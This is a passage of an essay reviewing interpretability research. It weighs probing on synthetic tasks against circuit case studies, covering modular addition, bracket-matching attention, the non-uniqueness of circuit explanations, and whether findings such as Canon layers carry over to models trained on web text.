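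In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group's nonlinear step. In both the Pizza and the Clock model, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed and ordinary attention were again nearly indistinguishable by this measure. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If so, a linear probe for the sum would do poorly before the MLP in both kinds of network.

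This is good evidence that the networks add in much the same way at first. But the scores of the two original models depended on the difference between $a$ and $b$ to very different degrees, so the models can't be identical throughout. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a circuit has different valid interpretations at different levels of abstraction. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but predicting which pairs will be hardest for it requires a more detailed one.

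The rules of addition may explain why circles recur. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives a closed, circle-like arrangement of the numbers from the fact that neither their order nor their grouping affects the sum. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that every neuron in a wide two-layer network learns a single frequency. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a neuron trained alone need not do so. The regularity therefore does not follow from the task alone, and a claim that networks always learn it should specify the architecture.

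### Many ways to attend to brackets

Attention patterns can vary far more between networks than the geometry of addition does. In bracket tasks, the obvious pattern is for each position to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer can solve the task without this pattern.

They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. A matched pair such as `()` has no effect on what may come next, so its two brackets should cancel out in the second layer's attention. If $u(x, y)$ is the contribution of bracket $y$ to the attention output at position $x$, before normalisation, then for every matched pair

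$$u(x, \text{opening}) + u(x, \text{closing}) = 0.$$

Without this balance, inserting enough copies of the pair would outweigh the bracket that has to close next. Under mild conditions, Wen and colleagues prove that a model of this kind needs the balance to predict optimally at every length, and that the balance is sufficient given suitable embeddings and a suitable MLP.

A transformer can satisfy the condition by attending equally to every token. In `[(){`, the contributions of `(` and `)` cancel, which leaves `[` at depth 1 and `{` at depth 2. An MLP can then pick out the deeper one. The attention pattern would be the same for any string of that length, so a reader could not infer the nesting from it. When Wen and colleagues restricted transformers to equal attention, the models reached over 99 per cent accuracy.

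Ordinary training also leads to varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, on strings with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy. On a test string of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. With one fixed choice of first layer, the difference was 0.24, so much of the variation seems to come from what the first layer can learn. Other choices of first layer and learning rate still gave patterns that differed greatly between models.

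A probe for depth would miss these differences. It would always succeed on the models with a fixed first layer, because the experimenters supplied the depth. Inspecting attention would reveal the differences but might suggest that the models have little in common. Successful models do share the balance, but it involves embeddings, queries, keys and values together, so nobody can check it by looking at one head. Among models with a fixed first layer, those with less balance did worse on strings about 16 times longer than those in training, and penalising imbalance during training improved accuracy.

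A single weight matrix can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers made by deleting parameters from the same large random network can compute different functions and still share any one chosen matrix. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

Interventions can still show what a particular model depends on. Sharma and colleagues' models, for example, did depend on the attention link to the matching bracket. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that other bracket models do too. The cfg3 results call for similar caution, since even a model restricted to plain averaging encoded the tree.

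### Too many explanations for one small network

Variation between networks would be less troubling if only one explanation fit the evidence about each network. This property is called identifiability, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

The main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both", which requires checking whether both inputs are 1, or as "A without B, or B without A", which doesn't require that check. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

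An exhaustive search starting from the network found 85 circuits that still computed XOR with everything else removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations, which are ways to assign logic gates, such as "and" and "or", to its neurons so that the gates' values match the neurons' activations. Across all the circuits, there were 45,543 interpretations.

Starting from the algorithm, the researchers took two candidate formulas and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. To test each match between a formula and a set of neurons, they patched an intermediate value from another input into both the formula and the network, then compared the outputs. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each formula, so the interventions could not determine which formula the network uses.

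Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

These counts overstate the problem for richer tasks. There are only 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs, so many gates will fit a neuron's activations by chance. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, a distinction that matters little to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. But a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits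 in its last layers alone.

Studies of language models have produced mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds different circuits with identical functions in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the differences may be mostly superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies defensible choices in the analysis and reports circuits that are not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons and finds many alternative circuits for uncertain answers, but fewer for confident ones.

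### What follows for both approaches

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of this ambiguity. The main problem with probes is underspecification, which means that many predictive models fit the same activations. The remedy is to restrict the allowed explanations, for example by preferring simple probes. For interventions, the main problem is overdetermination, because a network can contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. Addressing this requires more targeted interventions.

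In both cases, the useful experiment is one for which the remaining explanations predict different results. For example, the Clock and the Pizza give the same answers but different scores for pairs such as 2 and 6. When the usual tests can't separate the remaining explanations, as happened with XOR, stricter criteria may help. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving components out. Uniqueness matters for a claim about which algorithm the model runs, though they note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model.

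Using both approaches on one model can also help narrow down which mechanism it uses. In Chen and colleagues' number sequences, each number can be the sum of the previous two, modulo 127. They sometimes hid a number, such as $q_8$, and asked for $q_9$. A model could reconstruct $q_8$ and add it to $q_7$, or it could use $q_9 = 2q_7 + q_6$ directly. A probe for $q_9$ would succeed in either case. Chen and colleagues concluded from the attention patterns that models can use such alternative formulas. Given Wen and colleagues' results, attention alone is weak evidence, but changing $q_6$ and $q_7$ in the input and checking the effect on the answer would test this conclusion.

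The typical strengths and weaknesses of the two approaches are:

| | Synthetic tasks with probes | Circuit case studies |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers must know in advance | The latent variables, and preferably an algorithm that uses them | A behaviour, a way to score it, and suitable inputs for comparison |
| Unit studied | A property encoded in the hidden states of a layer | Heads, neurons, features and the connections between them |
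| Inputs and models | Thousands of generated inputs or more; often several models | From one prompt to thousands of similar ones; usually one model |
| Type of evidence | Prediction of known labels, compared with control tasks and untrained networks | Changes in the output after an intervention |
| Typical error | Assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can read | Assuming that a circuit that works is the only one, or that other models share it |
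| What it finds that the other misses | Information that models share despite different circuits, and where and when it becomes readable | How components combine information, including steps that nobody thought to label |

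## Do findings from synthetic tasks hold for models trained on ordinary text?

Researchers who study a small transformer on generated data might make three kinds of claim about models trained on ordinary text. The most modest is a prediction about behaviour, for example that these models also calculate quantities they don't need. Researchers can test this from the models' answers alone, by counting how often the behaviour occurs. The second is a recommendation about design, such as adding a component to every layer. To test it, they have to train otherwise identical models on ordinary text with and without the component. The most ambitious claim is that both kinds of model share a mechanism. Different mechanisms can produce similar answers, so researchers have to look inside the models trained on ordinary text and intervene on them.

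### The mistakes of GPT-4

In 2024, Ye and colleagues compared the errors of their iGSM models with those of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They made the problems easier for the GPT-4 models by using arithmetic modulo 5, allowing only four items per category, describing the structure graph in an introductory paragraph and providing five solved examples. They tested 30 problems for each solution length from 2 to 20 operations. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were close to guesses from 9 operations onwards, and GPT-4o's from 11. Always answering 0 would have been right about 32 per cent of the time.

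The models mostly interpreted the format and the problem correctly. Their errors were calculating unnecessary quantities or trying to calculate a quantity before they had its inputs. The iGSM models made both kinds of error, and probes had often misclassified the same quantities. Ye and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign that their findings apply more broadly, but they do not claim that the findings carry over directly to GPT-4, whose hidden states they could not probe.

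The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because once the arithmetic is easy, there are few other ways to get such a problem wrong. Ye and colleagues give examples of the errors but do not compare how often the two groups of models make them. The groups also differ, since the iGSM models almost never wrote an unnecessary quantity unless the question had been changed after the problem was generated. Both OpenAI models are long out of date, so their scores are not evidence about current models. An open model would allow a better test, because researchers could count its errors and probe its hidden states.

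### Why small training runs on ordinary text settle little

Academic researchers often compare architectures by training models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), the first paper in the series on architecture, Allen-Zhu found that at this scale a different random seed could change benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, while the architectures differed by only 1 to 2 points.

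Suppose one architecture scores 1 point higher than another on average, and each one's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points, so the worse architecture scores higher about a third of the time.

Repeating the runs would reduce this noise but would not help with skills that none of the models has learned. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, names another person born in the same year as each, and ends with a question about when one of these other people was born. Every model at this scale could only guess, so the test cannot show which architecture is better at reasoning. The average loss on web text is not a good substitute, because it mixes many skills.

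Allen-Zhu therefore compared architectures on five synthetic tasks, using models of up to roughly the size of GPT-2 small for most of them:

| Task | What the model has to do | Intended to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow up to 16 links through a shuffled list of pairs | Depth of reasoning |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order | Breadth of reasoning |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies after seeing each 100 times | Capacity for knowledge |
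| Mano | Evaluate nested expressions modulo 23 | Use of memorised facts, here the arithmetic tables |
| Lano | Generate valid strings from grammars like cfg3 | Grasp of hierarchical structure |

In Depo and Mano, the model has to answer without writing intermediate steps. All architectures were trained on the same data for the same number of training steps, at several learning rates. A low score therefore means that an architecture learns the skill slowly, but does not prove that it can't learn it.

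### Canon layers

These tasks led Allen-Zhu to add a small component to the transformer. To continue the sequence A B … A with another B, a transformer normally needs two attention layers. The first A cannot attend to the B after it, so one layer copies information about A forward to the position of B. A later layer can then search for the position that follows an A. The Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads in the indirect-object circuit work together in this way.

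Allen-Zhu considers it wasteful to use attention, which can search the whole text, just to pass information to the next token. A Canon layer does this directly, by adding a weighted sum of the current hidden state and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}.$$

Here $\odot$ means that each entry of a hidden state has its own learned weight. Canon layers are named after the musical canon, in which one voice repeats another's melody after a delay. They can go before or inside the attention step and before or inside the MLP, and the main experiments use all four places.

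An ordinary transformer scored almost zero on one version of Depo when it had to follow four links. With Canon layers, it scored over 50 per cent on eight links. Across the tasks, Allen-Zhu reports that Canon layers gave two to four times the reasoning depth, about 30 per cent more breadth and 10 to 15 per cent more capacity for knowledge.

Allen-Zhu attributes the large gain in depth to Canon layers making it easier to learn long chains by building on shorter ones. Saving one attention layer on a simple lookup cannot explain a gain that large. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned to follow one link equally fast, but the models with Canon layers learned longer chains much faster. Adding Canon layers only to the first block gave a small fraction of the benefit. These results fit the explanation, but they do not identify what the layers change inside the model.

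### From small tasks to 8 billion parameters

At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Canon layers brought no clear benefit to a standard transformer. Part 4.2, a paper from November 2026 on results mostly released in 2025, describes much larger runs. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen of them compare a standard transformer with one that has Canon layers:

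| Parameters / tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks, without → with | MMLU (exam questions), without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion / 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 |
| 3 billion / 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 |
| 1.3 billion / 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion / 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 |

The 16 models form eight pairs, each with one model with Canon layers and one without, trained with the same data, seed and learning rate. The model with Canon layers had the higher average in all eight pairs. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 28 per cent fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of the model without them.

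This is good but qualified evidence that the recommendation carries over to ordinary text. The models with Canon layers also used rotary position information in only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the gain comes from both changes combined. Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds, and invented the method being tested. Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, have since added similar short-range layers, but adopting a component is not a controlled test of it. The size of the benefit did not carry over in any obvious way, since reasoning depth on Depo increased several times over while scores on ordinary benchmarks rose by about one point.

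Other predictions concern linear models, which replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. The synthetic tasks suggested that much of what the more elaborate linear models add is short-range mixing, which Canon layers provide more simply. These predictions had mixed results on ordinary text:

| Prediction from the synthetic tasks | Result with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| With Canon layers, simple gated linear attention matches the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet | Within 0.3 points on the benchmark average, but 1 point behind on MMLU at 8 billion parameters |
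| Canon layers never make a linear model worse | Usually right, but the smallest Mamba2 model lost about 2 points on MMLU |
| Linear models are worse than transformers at retrieving information from the text | Confirmed: with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, no linear model found a stated birth year more than 73.3% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter transformers exceeded 97% |
| Linear models learn reasoning over several steps more slowly than transformers | Could not be tested, because no model reliably managed two steps |

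The last row refers to the question about people born in the same year, where guessing among the three stated years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. Larger models may well do better. But models with at most about 100 million parameters learned to follow 8 or 16 links on Depo, so a small model trained on suitable data can have a skill that a far larger model trained on ordinary text lacks. Evidence that iGSM models plan their solutions therefore does not show that a model trained on web text would do so.

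Allen-Zhu goes further and concludes that synthetic tasks can reveal differences between architectures that ordinary pretraining misses. Canon layers support this view, since they showed no benefit in the small runs but did with at least ten times as many tokens and better text. However, if researchers can blame every missing effect on too small an experiment, no result on ordinary text could count against the synthetic tasks. The prediction about reasoning over several steps will remain untested until researchers compare models that can do the task.

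The biography experiments also led to a recommendation to reword facts in the training text. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset includes web text rewritten by language models, which Allen-Zhu sees as an application of the biography findings. In Nvidia's comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, the one trained on this dataset averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, while models trained on two datasets that were filtered but not reworded averaged 57.0 and 53.2. But the datasets also differ in how Nvidia and others selected the text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewording.

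### Do synthetic tasks make useful training data?

A synthetic task can be a good test of a model without being good training data. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (Rubin, 2026) separated these two uses. Rubin trained small models on data that was always 70 per cent ordinary Python code. The remaining 30 per cent was a varying mixture of programming exercises with solutions, 12 new synthetic tasks and 15 classic ones, including copying, parity and bracket completion. Rubin then gave all the models the same further training on programming exercises and tested them on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, with 20 attempts per problem.

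The model solved 15.9 per cent of the problems when the varying part contained only the new synthetic tasks. Replacing a quarter, half and three quarters of those tasks with programming exercises raised the score to 18.9, 20.7 and 22.6 per cent respectively. With programming exercises alone, the score fell to 19.5 per cent. A model trained only on ordinary code solved 16.5 per cent.

A limited share of synthetic tasks may therefore help, but the evidence is tentative. The model trained on the best mixture solved 37 problems, only five more than the model trained on programming exercises alone. Rubin also reported each model's best score from ten points in its further training, which tends to inflate results. The programming exercises also had an advantage because the further training used the same collection.

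The models learned 10 of the 12 new synthetic tasks and 4 of the 15 classic ones better when the task made up more of their training data, although only eight of these 14 results survived a correction for multiple tests. Learning a synthetic task better did not necessarily improve the models' programming. Rubin also tried an automatic scheduler that favours data on which the loss is predicted to fall most. It reduced the programming exercises to between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent of the varying part of the training data, and the resulting models scored 2.4 to 11 points below comparable models trained on fixed mixtures.

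### What probes find in models of natural language

The largest body of evidence on mechanisms in models trained on ordinary text concerns syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers, collected up to July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 per cent recovered syntactic information from the hidden states. Among the 56 that reported where probes worked best, it was most often in the middle layers, though other layers usually contained some of the information too.

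This agrees with the finding from cfg3 that training on next-token prediction can lead a model to encode a tree. It does not support the suggestion that the model computes the tree by something like dynamic programming. English has much less local ambiguity than cfg3, so a model trained on it could use simpler methods.

Little of the evidence in the review concerns mechanisms, since only 19 per cent of the studies used interventions. BERT and its variants account for 58 per cent of the results, and 69 per cent of the articles cover only English. The 85 per cent may also be too high, because journals and conferences tend to favour positive results.

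On BLiMP, the benchmark of sentence pairs, the median model scored above 85 per cent on every kind of agreement but below 75 per cent on several phenomena closer to meaning, such as which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. Probes showed no comparable difference between phenomena. Graichen and colleagues therefore conclude, as Agarwal and colleagues did, that a probe's success does not reliably measure how well a model represents or uses syntax.

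Some studies do provide causal evidence. Graichen and colleagues describe one in which researchers found components of the language model Gemma 2B that make verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. When the researchers shifted the activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the model's choice between singular and plural verbs flipped. To show that a mechanism found with an artificial grammar also exists in models trained on ordinary text, researchers would need similar experiments that test a prediction from the artificial grammar.

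### What would count as the same mechanism?

Two models rarely use exactly the same components, so a claim that a mechanism transfers has to specify what stays the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five possibilities:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
- **Development:** the components appear at a similar point in training.
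- **Position:** they are in similar layers, perhaps relative to the model's depth.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of parameters or activations.

Trott tested development and position on heads that attend to the preceding token. For a text of $n$ tokens, the measure is a head's average attention from each token to the one before it:

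$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} a_{t,t-1}.$$

A head scores 1 if it attends only to the preceding token. Trott calculated this score at 16 points during training, for nine training runs of each of four Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, heads that attend strongly to the preceding token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed such heads somewhat earlier, and the heads reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied considerably more.

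This suggests that when a mechanism appears may generalise better than where it appears. But all these models share an architecture and training data. Moving from synthetic data to ordinary text is a much harder test, because it changes the data and usually the model's size. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and notes that this is not enough to establish what they do.

Allen-Zhu argued that transformers have to use attention to pass information between neighbouring tokens, and Trott found heads with the attention pattern this requires in ordinary language models of every size tested. If Canon layers pass this information instead, such heads should be weaker or rarer in models with Canon layers. Researchers can check this because Allen-Zhu has released trained transformers with and without Canon layers.

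### Does the designer create the neat result?

One objection to synthetic tasks is that their neat results come from the designer's choices. iGSM gives a model almost unlimited problems with the same kind of dependency graph, and the model has nothing else to learn. A model trained on web text must divide its parameters among many tasks, sees few problems of any one kind, and may do well enough with recall and shortcuts.

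The Othello results show that this concern is realistic. Although the rules were the same, the model trained on random games tracked the board more accurately and coherently than the one trained on tournament games, which are closer to natural data.

Allen-Zhu defends idealised experiments by comparing them to frictionless planes and vacuum chambers, which helped physicists find basic laws by removing complications. This is a fair reason to do such experiments. But physicists can also calculate the effects of friction, and nobody has a comparable rule for using a gain on Depo to predict the effect on a model trained on web text.

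Pairs of models trained on web text with and without Canon layers isolate the effect of that design change quite well. The usual defense of synthetic tasks, that ordinary text cannot isolate a cause, is therefore only partly true. But researchers cannot change one hidden property of web text, such as the number of steps in every argument, and leave everything else the same. They need generated data to find out which property of the training text leads a model to learn a particular mechanism.

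Ye and colleagues acknowledge that iGSM may differ greatly from the data used to train large models. They expect future models to rely more on synthetic maths problems, and suggest using existing language models to rewrite iGSM problems in more natural language while keeping the logic. Researchers could mix the rewritten problems into ordinary text in varying proportions and still know how the quantities in each problem depend on one another. They could then test at what proportion, if any, a model no longer identifies the necessary quantities before starting its solution.
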